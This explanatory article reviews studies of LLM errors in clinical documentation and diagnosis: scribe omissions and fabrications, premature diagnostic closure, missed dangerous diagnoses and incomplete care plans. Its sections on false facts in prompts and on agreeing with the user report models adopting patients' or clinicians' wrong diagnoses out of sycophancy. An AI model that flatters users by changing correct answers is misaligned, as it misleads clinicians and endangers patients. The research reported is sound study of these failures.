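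A chart often uses similar words for what staff considered, ordered and did, and an AI-generated summary can confuse them. One GPT-4 summary of an emergency visit listed acetaminophen (paracetamol) as given, when a doctor had ordered it but the patient never received it. Another gave the final plan as waiting for laboratory results and psychiatric advice. That was the plan at shift handover, but the doctors later decided that the patient was safe to go home. A summary can also understate how far care has progressed. One described a colonoscopy as something staff had advised the patient to get, when it was already booked.

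A summary can easily drop the words that show an action was only proposed, such as "consider" or "if the pain persists", while keeping the name of the drug. It can also drop the times that show which of two plans came last. A care plan based on the summary may then schedule the next dose around an earlier one that the patient never received, or leave out a test that the summary wrongly lists as done.

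### Wrong drugs and misread abbreviations

In the Ontario test, notes from 12 of the 20 vendors named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The Auditor General doesn't identify the drug or the step that failed, but mishearing is the most likely cause. Speech recognition matches sounds to probable words, and many drug names are rare and sound like others. Hydralazine, for example, lowers blood pressure, while hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety. If the transcript contains a garbled name, the LLM may replace it with a real drug, and the reader won't see the misspelling that would have revealed the mistake.

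Every vendor's scribe worked from the same two recordings, so the 12 in 20 that got a drug wrong may all have failed on one difficult name. The figure therefore does not mean that scribes get 60% of drugs wrong. If they did all fail on the same name, switching to another product or checking one scribe against another may not remove the error.

Expanding abbreviations can cause a similar problem, though none of these studies counts such errors separately. The San Diego physician used "AS" for aortic stenosis, but it can also mean ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Suppose a patient's problem list contains only "AS" and the summary spells out the wrong disease. The reader sees a complete diagnosis and no sign that the source was ambiguous, whereas leaving "AS" unexpanded would have preserved the ambiguity.

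### Lost details

In Ontario, the notes most often left out details about mental health. Notes from 17 of the 20 vendors missed key mental health details in at least one of the two consultations, and notes from six missed them in both. Draper and colleagues similarly found that scribes often left out stress at work, a patient's fear of cancer or dementia, and the effects of medication. In San Diego, one summary omitted that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarised. Two of the three most dangerous errors in GPT-4's emergency summaries were also omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke alert, and another left out a patient's measured eye pressure.

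Summaries are meant to leave things out. The emergency notes had a median length of about 800 words, and GPT-4's summaries had a median of 235. But the software may not adjust the length to how much matters. Draper and colleagues found that each scribe produced notes of roughly constant length, whether the consultation took five minutes or 11, so the note for a long, complicated consultation has to leave out more. Choosing a wordier product would not obviously help, since longer notes did not have significantly fewer errors overall or significantly fewer serious ones.

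A summary can also omit information because the model never received it. The San Diego tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words), including both the notes and the summary. One physician complained that a summary covered just two notes. Current models accept far more text, but a product may still give them only part of the chart. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on another Epic tool, used in seven hospitals. The 706 summaries in the preprint drew on an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes.

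Hospital notes are highly repetitive, so the tool probably lost much less than 94% of the information. But a fact that appears only in an unread note cannot reach the summary. The preprint also reports 385 cases in which the tool generated a summary twice, and the two versions matched in meaning in only 37.9% of them. A detail missing from one version may therefore appear in the other, and someone who reads only one version has no way to know.

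### How often errors occur, and in which part of the note

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, mostly using a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and varying the prompt or the workflow. The consultations were simulated primary care visits, apart from a final set of public test cases. Two doctors compared each of 12,999 note sentences with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors found no support for 191 sentences (1.47%) and rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management if uncorrected. They also checked the 49,590 transcript sentences and found 1,712 (3.45%) with relevant content that the notes left out. Of these omissions, 286 (16.7%) were major.

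Only 82 of the 191 sentences counted in the 1.47% figure were fabrications in the strict sense, although it is often quoted as a fabrication rate. The others were the 56 reversed negatives, 33 sentences that mixed up unrelated topics and 20 that gave a cause nobody had stated.

The two percentages also understate how much more common omissions were than unsupported sentences. The notes had nine times as many omissions, and more than three times as many major ones. The omission rate is only a little more than twice as high because it is a share of the sentences in the consultation, which has nearly four times as many sentences as the note. An unsupported sentence is more likely to be major than an omission, as Asgari and colleagues emphasise, but the total number of errors also matters for the patient.

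Draper and colleagues found similar results for commercial scribes. Omissions made up 84% of all errors. Four doctors rated each error's severity from 1 to 5, and only 5.3% of omissions averaged 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of fabrications and 17.6% of alterations. Because omissions were so common, they still accounted for 60% of the serious errors.

The accuracy of an AI-generated note depends heavily on instructions that the product's user never sees. In one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This method produced 54 unsupported statements in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments. The two best configurations produced one and two major unsupported statements in 25 notes, and one of them had no major omissions. However, the team had repeatedly tuned its prompts on the same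 set of consultations, and every author worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe. An independent test on new consultations might well give worse results.

False additions are concentrated in the plan, the part that colleagues and patients act on. If the paper's percentages are shares of all 191 unsupported sentences, as the arithmetic suggests, about 40 of the 84 major ones were in that section. In the emergency summaries, too, most fabrications appeared either in the plan or under other events of the visit.

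Omissions mostly affect earlier parts of the note. GPT-4 left out something from the physical examination in 20% of its emergency summaries and something from the history of the complaint in 10%. In the notes Asgari and colleagues studied, 55% of major omissions concerned the current problem and 35% concerned the patient's past illnesses, medicines, allergies, family or social circumstances. Only 10% concerned the explanation and plan.

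Error counts also varied with the kind of consultation. Draper and colleagues counted a median of five errors per note for a patient with a rash and none for a patient with headaches. The clinician gave the headache patient a clear diagnosis and treatment plan, while the cause of the rash was uncertain and needed tests. With only eight consultations, other differences could explain the gap, but the result suggests that notes are least reliable when the clinician is still undecided, which is also when later readers depend on them most.

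### Why the published rates cannot be compared

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because the models and tasks differ, but also because researchers count different things.

| Source | What was counted | False or unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
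| Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 | summaries with at least one error | 42% with a fabrication, 10% with an alteration | 47% |
| Auditor General of Ontario | vendors with at least one error in two notes | 9 of 20 with a fabrication, 12 of 20 with a wrong drug | 17 of 20 |
| Kahl and colleagues | physicians' comments on 147 summaries | 5 | 46 |
| Yesil Science, on the preprint | single facts flagged by software | 11.79% | not reported |

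A rate per sentence always looks lower than a rate per note, since a note has many sentences and needs only one bad one to count. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 28.9 sentences. Assume that every note has that length, that every sentence has the same 1.47% chance of being unsupported, and that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a note contains at least one unsupported sentence is then

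$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{28.9} \approx 0.35$$

So an error rate of 1.47% of sentences corresponds to about 35% of notes, which is close to the 42% that Williams and colleagues found with a GPT-4 version of the same date. The same calculation for major errors alone gives 17% of notes. If the notes were twice as long, the 1.47% rate would affect about 58% of them.

The third assumption is the weakest, because errors cluster. If every unsupported sentence had been in a different note, 42% of the 450 notes would have had one. Clustering puts several in the same note, which lowers that share. Errors are known to cluster in the experiment with the list of facts, and calculating it separately from the other 17 experiments lowers the estimate from 35% to about 31%. Clustering within those 17 would lower it further.

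The share of vendors found to fabricate something depends on how many recordings each one is tested on. A scribe that fabricates something in 26% of its notes has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in two notes, which matches Ontario's nine in 20. In a test with ten recordings, that chance would be 95%.

The Ontario vendors also generated their notes offline. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the Auditor General points out that they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. The products' true performance may therefore have been worse. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, with no minimum, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still won approval. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors arose in testing, not during medical appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems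 for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is a fair point about harm to patients, but it is no reason to expect the same products to make fewer mistakes in a clinic.

The method used to find errors matters at least as much as the unit. In the preprint on the Epic tool, software split 671 summaries into 40,452 single facts and flagged 11.79% of them. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts fabricated, but physicians had checked the final version of the software on only five summaries, agreeing with it on 97% of 295 facts. If every disagreement was a false alarm, and false alarms were as common in the other summaries, the true rate would be about 9%.

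Even the lower figure would mean about five false facts per summary, since the average summary contained 60. In Kahl and colleagues' study, San Diego physicians made only five comments about false information on 147 summaries from their Epic tool. The tools and patients differed, but the physicians were also just noting whatever struck them, while the software checked every fact. People who don't check line by line probably miss most small errors.

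### Human notes contain errors too

An AI scribe's error rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the notes it replaces. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. When they had clinicians write notes from the study's test transcripts, the clinicians made slightly more unsupported statements than GPT-4 but fewer omissions.

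Hospital discharge summaries gave a similar result. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior doctors compared the two kinds of summary for 100 admissions in San Francisco, without knowing which was which. They rated the two kinds equal in overall quality. Healthcare Innovation reports that the LLM's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but that the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain fabrications. Some of the physicians' apparent fabrications may have been true, since a doctor can remember details about a patient that nobody wrote down, which an LLM cannot do.

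The comparison least favourable to AI scribes appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration used recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from the recordings, according to UW Medicine (2026), the lead author's institution. NEJM Clinician reports that each visit had three human notes and that six raters scored the quality of the notes without knowing their origin.

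The scribes scored lower than the clinicians on all five visits. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports a largest gap of 23 points on a 50-point scale. The Hospitalist reports that the scribes did worse on every aspect of quality, including accuracy and thoroughness, and had most difficulty with background noise and masks. Two of the five recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks, so the study was partly a test of transcription in poor conditions. But the clinicians did better with the same recordings, and real consulting rooms can be noisy.

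A small outpatient trial found the opposite. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 for quality, and the clinicians' own notes averaged 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). Eighteen pairs are too few to draw firm conclusions from that difference, but the result shows how a note can score higher overall while containing more false statements, because scoring instruments of this kind add accuracy to qualities such as organisation.

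Differences between the human notes may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. The outpatient clinicians' notes reflected everyday practice, with its time pressure, whereas Reddy and colleagues' clinicians wrote theirs for a study. If so, a scribe's notes may be better than rushed human notes but worse than careful ones.

Note quality also varies with the patient. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes over 710 emergency visits. Quality was similar for adults, but the AI's notes were worse for children. A parent often speaks for a child, and the software seems to have trouble with extra voices. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a test of six products in Canadian primary care, found that conditions including multiple speakers,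 side conversations and medical complexity affected the quality of transcripts and notes.

Newer models probably fabricate less, but their summaries can still omit or alter information. In a ten-week Stanford pilot described by TechTarget, 11 hospital doctors received draft summaries from a multi-step system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. In their feedback on 100 drafts, the doctors reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and fabrications in 2%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*.

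The Stanford percentages come from feedback that doctors gave during their ordinary work. These doctors may have noticed less than the paid or dedicated reviewers in other studies. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors in the pilot edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Few edits to a draft are therefore poor evidence that it was accurate.

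## Differentials that settle too early or follow a false lead

An LLM's differential can be wrong even when every fact in the note is right. The model may commit to one diagnosis before the facts support it, leave out a dangerous diagnosis because it is less likely, or follow a familiar pattern although one detail doesn't fit. It may also reason from a false fact in the note or from the user's wrong guess. Researchers have produced all of these errors in experiments, some of them with models that equal or beat physicians on other diagnostic tests.

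### How a model builds a differential

Suppose a doctor types: "Man, 58, burning pain behind the breastbone for three weeks, worse after dinner, antacids help a little. Differential?" In the text the model learned from, words like these mostly appear near "acid reflux", so reflux is the most probable first entry. The model then predicts the next entry from text that includes "reflux", so gastritis and stomach ulcer may follow because they often appear in the same lists. If the model then gives reasons, it is justifying diagnoses it has already written. A reasoning model can consider and reject candidates before it answers, but it has only the same short description to work from.

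The doctor didn't mention that the man's pain also comes on when he climbs stairs, which suggests angina, pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle. Many models would still list heart disease because textbook chapters on chest pain do, but nothing in the doctor's typed text supports ranking it first.

### Committing before the facts are in

Doctors also make this error, which they call premature closure. It means no longer considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis. *CLIMB* (2026) cites a study of diagnostic errors in internal medicine in which premature closure was the most common cognitive factor.

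Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, isolated the effect in LLMs by varying only the point at which the model received the question. They split 1,035 exam-style cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. In one version, the question and answer options came first, with an instruction to wait for enough information before answering. In the other, the question came last.

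GPT-5-mini's first answer was right in 76.5% of the 600 cases from a US licensing-exam collection when the question came first. When the question came last, the model was right in 95.0% of cases, almost the same as when it received the whole case at once (95.5%). The model could solve most of these cases but often answered too soon. The table shows results for cases cut into nine pieces.

| Model | Average turn of first answer | First answer right | Right when given the whole case | No final answer |
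|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 90.1% | 96.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.7 | 80.4% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.1 | 67.8% | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| Med42-70B | 1.0 | 40.7% | 90.7% | 0.0% |

Med42-70B, an open model specialised in medicine, almost always answered before receiving any clinical facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited much longer, but in about a fifth of cases it still had not answered after receiving all of them.

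Laboratory results seemed to trigger early answers. GPT-5-mini answered immediately in 75% of cases when the results arrived at the second of ten turns, but in only 13.9% when they arrived at the fifth. The true effect may be smaller, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases and the model had probably answered many of them before the fifth turn. Still, a clinician who opens a prompt with one striking blood result may get a differential built around it.

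Early mistakes were often reversible. As more facts arrived, GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of the licensing-exam cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found something similar when models chose when to stop and pick one of ten diagnoses. In cases where a model had stopped too soon and been wrong, supplying evidence up to the point where it was sufficient made the right diagnosis the model's most probable choice 49.2% to 78.4% of the time, depending on the model. But a draft differential is usually a single answer to a single request, so the model will correct it only if someone supplies the missing facts.

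*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that could request information before answering, stopped too early. It diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia and moved on to fluids and drugs to raise the blood pressure. The patient had acute myeloid leukaemia. The model had not requested a full blood count, which would have shown leukaemic cells and a severe shortage of normal ones, even though it had been told that the cases tested haematology. The patient may also have had pneumonia, since leukaemia makes serious infection more likely, but a plan for pneumonia alone would leave the leukaemia untreated.

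*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines premature closure more broadly, as any answer given when the model should have asked for more information, declined or referred the person elsewhere. Five leading models answered inappropriately on an average of 30% of 861 open-ended health questions. The figure was 78% on 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke the error. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the rates but did not eliminate the problem.

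### Giving a new fact the right weight

Waiting for more facts helps only if the model then weighs them properly. Bayes' rule describes how much a finding should change the odds of a diagnosis:

$$\text{odds after the finding} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{disease})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{no disease})}$$

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a diagnosis has a 20% chance of being correct, which is odds of 1 to 4. A finding twice as common in people with the disease as in people without it has a ratio of 2 and changes the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. A finding equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

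Medical schools assess this skill with script concordance tests. Each question describes a patient, adds a new fact, and asks how much more or less likely a diagnosis has become, or how the fact affects a treatment decision. Examiners score the answers against those of an expert panel. PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 study in which McCoy and colleagues tested LLMs on 750 such questions. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, GPT-4o scored 63.9%, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. Reasoning models matched or beat medical students on several of the component exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They chose extreme shifts too often and changed their estimates when the new fact should have made no difference.

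PcMed Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible. In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored lower than GPT-4o, which gave this idea some support. But o3, also a reasoning model, later scored highest, so reasoning alone can't explain the poor results.

A more recent paper, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), found no overreaction to irrelevant facts. Models estimated a patient's risk as evidence about the patient's breathing changed. Across 4,545 changes, neutral information never altered the estimate, and repeated information left it unchanged 97% of the time. However, strong signs of deterioration moved the estimate more than strong signs of improvement did, even after the researchers allowed for how far it could still move in each direction. A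 differential updated in this way might keep a serious complication too high on the list after the patient has started to recover.

### The dangerous diagnosis that is missing

A list ordered by likelihood can be accurate and still unsafe. If the man with burning chest pain has an 85% chance of reflux and a 5% chance of heart disease, reflux belongs at the top, but heart disease must still be on the list because missing it could kill him. If the list has room for only three or five entries, heart disease can be left out in favor of harmless stomach complaints.

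Ordinary accuracy figures don't measure this error, because they measure only whether the model named the disease the patient turned out to have. If the man has reflux, a list that includes reflux but omits heart disease counts as correct.

For *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models during 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They took the models through 29 teaching cases stage by stage and scored the differential separately. The models did worst on the differential, where the failure rate often exceeded 80%, and best on the final diagnosis, which Medical Economics reports they got right more than 90% of the time.

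The 80% failure rate exaggerates how poorly the models did, because to pass a question a model had to select every diagnosis that applied and no others. A model that judged each of seven diagnoses correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all seven right only 21% of the time (0.8^7), a failure rate of 79%. In the study's regression analysis of accuracy, differential questions scored only about 21 percentage points below final-diagnosis questions. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings switched off and did not give the test to physicians. The differential was clearly the weakest stage, but the study does not show how often a missed diagnosis was a dangerous one.

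In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) had LLMs play both patient and doctor, used other LLMs to identify the doctor's mistakes, and turned each mistake into a short question. At least one of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated 294 of 593 mistakes in differential diagnosis and 1,275 of 1,721 in patient safety and triage. These shares are inflated because, when both models avoided a mistake, the software could write a harder version of the question and test them again.

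Medical experts then confirmed 211 of the repeated mistakes, and the team tested 12 models on them. GPT-5.2 did best, avoiding 53%, while Claude Opus 4.5 avoided 28%. Of 36 questions about heart-related safety, GPT-5.2 got 30 right and Claude Opus 4.5 got seven. No model got more than three of the nine questions about urgency right. The test used only questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had already failed, so these are not error rates for ordinary use. But some safety mistakes do recur across models from different companies, so a second chatbot may miss the same emergency as the first.

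### A familiar pattern with one detail that breaks it

Most patients who fit a pattern have the disease that goes with it, and both doctors and LLMs use this as a shortcut. The shortcut can lead to an error psychologists call the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps someone from seeing that it doesn't fit.

*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 100 multiple-choice questions designed to mislead anyone who answers by habit. In one, a patient on blood thinners has become less alert. Doctors would usually suspect bleeding in the brain and order a CT scan of the head. But this patient has anencephaly, a condition in which the brain has not developed. The question is based on the premise that someone without a brain can't bleed into it, so the right answer is to gather more information.

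An earlier paper on the same questions, *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025), attributed older models' failures partly to their reliance on tasks seen often in training. Strong reasoning models have since caught up with physicians on these questions. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 75% over 15 runs, against 66% for five physicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians either. Models without reasoning still did poorly.

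On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude 4.1 Opus was consistently right on 55% and consistently wrong on 25%. A model may catch an exception that its reviewer would miss, though on some questions both will make the same mistake. The comparison group was only five physicians. The questions were contrived, and their multiple-choice format makes them easier than a free-text draft.

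Researchers can also test for pattern matching by altering existing exam questions. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes how Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the only correct choice, unlike "insufficient information" in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' experiment. The researchers concluded that the models they tested were not ready for clinical work. That conclusion needs retesting on current models, given how much reasoning models have improved on Shidara and colleagues' questions.

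The detail that doesn't fit the pattern is usually mundane. Reflux readily explains the man's pain after dinner, but not his pain on the stairs, which starts with effort and stops with rest. If the doctor enters that detail, a strong current model will probably pick it up. The greater risk is that the detail never reaches the model, or that a weaker model inside a clinical product misses it.

### False facts in the prompt

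Some researchers plant a false detail in a case to test whether the model flags it. The title of a 2025 paper by Omar and colleagues describes LLMs as "highly vulnerable" to such attacks. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review, classes that paper's design as intentional misrepresentation that does not mimic real-world use. This is a fair criticism of the exact rates such studies produce, since few users try to deceive the software. But false facts also get into prompts by accident, as when a scribe records a relative's remark about asthma as a diagnosis, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

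Invented diseases are a cleaner test because no evidence can support them. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a different diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. When the patient claimed a made-up illness such as "Avernex syndrome", Gemma-3-27B ranked it first in 50.0% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The best recent models thus seem to resist invented diseases, but a wrong diagnosis is much harder to detect when the disease is real.

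### Agreeing with the user's guess

When the simulated patients proposed a real disease close to the right one, the nine models adopted it 32.1% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user "sycophancy". It probably comes in part from training on people's ratings, which can reward agreement.

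The models also often switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. Counting all switches, Claude Sonnet 5 replaced its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of these conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 41.5%. Both lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the licensing-exam cases. When the patient expressed mild doubt without naming another disease, the leading diagnosis changed 65.0% of the time across the nine models. High stated confidence did little to prevent these changes, which is another sign of imperfect calibration. After such doubt, MedGemma-27B dropped 26.7% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, and Llama-3.1-8B dropped 93.5%.

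The patients were simulated and the models ran with their thinking modes off, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. Still, if a reviewer replies "Are you sure?" to a draft and the model changes its answer, the change is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong.

A wrong suggestion can mislead a model more when it comes from a clinician than from a layperson. In *ROUNDS*, seven models first diagnosed 1,035 cases and then received the same wrong diagnosis for each case, attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' version. GPT-5-mini changed 116 right diagnoses to wrong ones when the advice came from clinicians and 15 when it came from neighbours. Of those 116 wrong diagnoses, 88% matched the suggestion. When the two versions differed only in the source, the gap was smaller but remained, with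 64.9% accuracy after the clinicians' advice and 71.8% after the neighbours'.

Medical training seems to make a model less likely to defer to patients who are wrong, but more likely to defer to clinicians who are wrong. Manoranjan and colleagues found that MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma, gave in to patients less often than Gemma did. In *ROUNDS*, the same model was right on 60.3% of licensing-exam cases after bad advice from neighbours but on only 25.7% after bad advice from clinicians. Perhaps it has learned from medical text that clinicians' diagnoses are usually right. That assumption would be sensible in general but unhelpful in a tool meant to give clinicians a second opinion.

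Users can prompt a model to agree with them just by giving their own answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) found that an AI opinion overlapped more with the clinician's when the model had already seen the clinician's answer. Naming a second possibility may help. In *ROUNDS*, GPT-5-mini was right 59.4% of the time when the advice mentioned only the wrong diagnosis, and 82.9% when it mentioned both the wrong and the right one without saying how many clinicians backed each. This works only if the user has thought of the right diagnosis, and users are least likely to have done so in the cases where they most need help.

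### Why models can still beat physicians at diagnosis

The evidence that LLMs are good diagnosticians is strong. In a *Science* study reported by epocrates, OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases. Its differential included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to NEJM Journal Watch, Google's AMIE listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians on more than 300 cases from the same series, even though only the physicians saw test results.

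Everett and colleagues tested 70 doctors on up to six cases each. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75%, while a customised GPT-4 working alone scored 87%. Answers earned marks for plausible alternative diagnoses and for the evidence for and against each, so the model's advantage extended beyond naming the final diagnosis.

Much of the apparent conflict with the failures described above arises because the studies gave the models different information. A clinician writing up a case for publication knows the diagnosis and chooses which findings to include, so even without test results, the history contains the clues later recognised as important. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their written cases treated history-taking, examination and the choice of tests as already done. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the same cases differed by almost 19 points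 depending on whether it answered early or after seeing everything. The emergency department results suggest that models can also do well with real records, but staff had already questioned and examined those patients.

A model can also score well for listing the correct diagnosis without ranking it first. In the *Science* study, o1 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of the published cases. In about 38 of the 143 cases, it listed the correct diagnosis lower down, so a care plan based on the top entry would have treated the wrong disease. Counting near misses raises o1's score to 97.9%, but closely related diseases can need different treatment.

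A model can beat physicians on hard cases and still be wrong often. Claude 4.1 Opus did at least as well as the doctors on Shidara and colleagues' questions but missed a quarter of them. A reviewer therefore has good reason to take an unexpected entry in a differential seriously and to check the top entry before accepting it.

### What to check in a differential

The reviewer first checks which of the proposed diagnoses, if any, explains each abnormal finding in the source record. The draft's rationale is a poor substitute for the record because it may mention only the findings that fit. For the man with chest pain, reflux doesn't explain his pain on the stairs.

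Several findings that fit a diagnosis may amount to only one piece of evidence. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its top mark for revising a differential only if the model avoids counting related findings twice. Suppose an infection has a 10% chance, and that fever, a raised white cell count and a raised inflammatory marker each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the three findings were independent, they would together raise the chance to 75%. If they all reflect the same inflammation, the chance is closer to 25%, and other causes of inflammation belong in the differential.

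The reviewer should next check the dangerous diagnoses, which for chest pain include a heart attack, a blood clot in the lungs and a tear in the aorta. Each should either appear in the differential or be ruled out by a specific fact in the record. The plan should not dismiss a diagnosis as unlikely only because nobody asked the relevant question.

The reviewer then looks for a question or test whose result would differ between the leading diagnoses. For the man with chest pain, a useful question is whether the pain comes on when he climbs stairs on an empty stomach and fades within minutes of resting. If it does, angina becomes much more likely and he needs prompt assessment of his heart. Relief from antacids is a poor way to tell reflux from angina, because some people with heart pain report it too. A heart tracing and a blood test for heart damage can reveal a heart attack, but normal results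 would not rule out angina. If the draft diagnoses reflux and recommends a month of acid-suppressing tablets without checking whether effort brings on the pain, the diagnosis is premature.

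## Actions missing from care plans

A care plan can follow from the right diagnosis and contain only sound advice, yet leave out the most important action. The *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* from ARISE, the research network behind the NOHARM benchmark, includes a sample answer about a patient who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. The answer recommends referring the patient urgently to an allergist and holding the next dose until the allergist has cleared it. If a plan included the referral but not the instruction to hold the dose, all its advice would be correct, but the patient might get the drug again before seeing the allergist.

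Missing actions are harder to spot than mistakes because the reviewer has to think of them unprompted. A reviewer who has just agreed with seven sensible items may also feel that the plan is complete. Checking software can miss omissions too. For example, a drug-interaction checker examines the drugs named in a plan, so it won't warn that a referral is missing.

An LLM can end a list of actions before it includes everything the patient needs, because the model stops when an ending is the most probable continuation. A narrow question can also lead to an incomplete plan. A doctor who asks which antibiotic to use may get good advice about antibiotics but none about when the patient should come back.

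### How NOHARM finds what is missing

Researchers can count omissions only if they know what each plan should have contained. The NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) benchmark provides a list of rated actions for every case. Wu and colleagues began with 16,399 electronic consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford Health Care. They kept 4,356 recent consultations that had a specialist's reply, and three physicians picked 149 candidates from random samples of these. Specialists then reviewed the candidates, and any candidate that one of them rejected was excluded. The benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

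The physicians changed ages, laboratory values and other details that didn't affect the answer, so that nobody could identify the patients. In 61% of cases, the team also made small changes to the recommendations or added missing information.

The team listed possible actions by asking eight LLMs for good and bad recommendations in each case. They then merged similar suggestions, reducing 17,278 to 4,249, or about 42 per case, covering tests, drugs, procedures, advice and follow-up. Three physicians independently rated every action on the 1-to-9 scale. Their ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions.

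The system being tested writes its plan in free text. One LLM picks out the plan's actions and matches them to the list, and a second LLM corrects the first one's errors. The LLMs decide only whether the plan contains each listed action, fully or in part. The physicians' ratings determine how much each action matters.

### Scoring a small plan

NOHARM gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. An appropriate action has the weight of the error that leaving it out would be. Two measures then separate omissions from commissions. Recall falls when a plan leaves out appropriate actions, and precision falls when it includes inappropriate ones:

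$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{weight of the appropriate actions in the plan}}{\text{weight of all appropriate actions for the case}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{weight of the appropriate actions in the plan}}{\text{weight of all rated actions in the plan}}$$

A draft care plan for a woman with an uncomplicated urinary infection might propose a urine test, five days of nitrofurantoin and an ultrasound scan of her kidneys. The ratings below are invented, and all three raters agree on each.

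| Action | Rating | Weight | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin for five days | 9 | 24 | yes |
| Urine test | 8 | 8 | yes |
| Advice on when to return | 8 | 8 | no |
| Advice to drink enough water | 7 | 1 | no |
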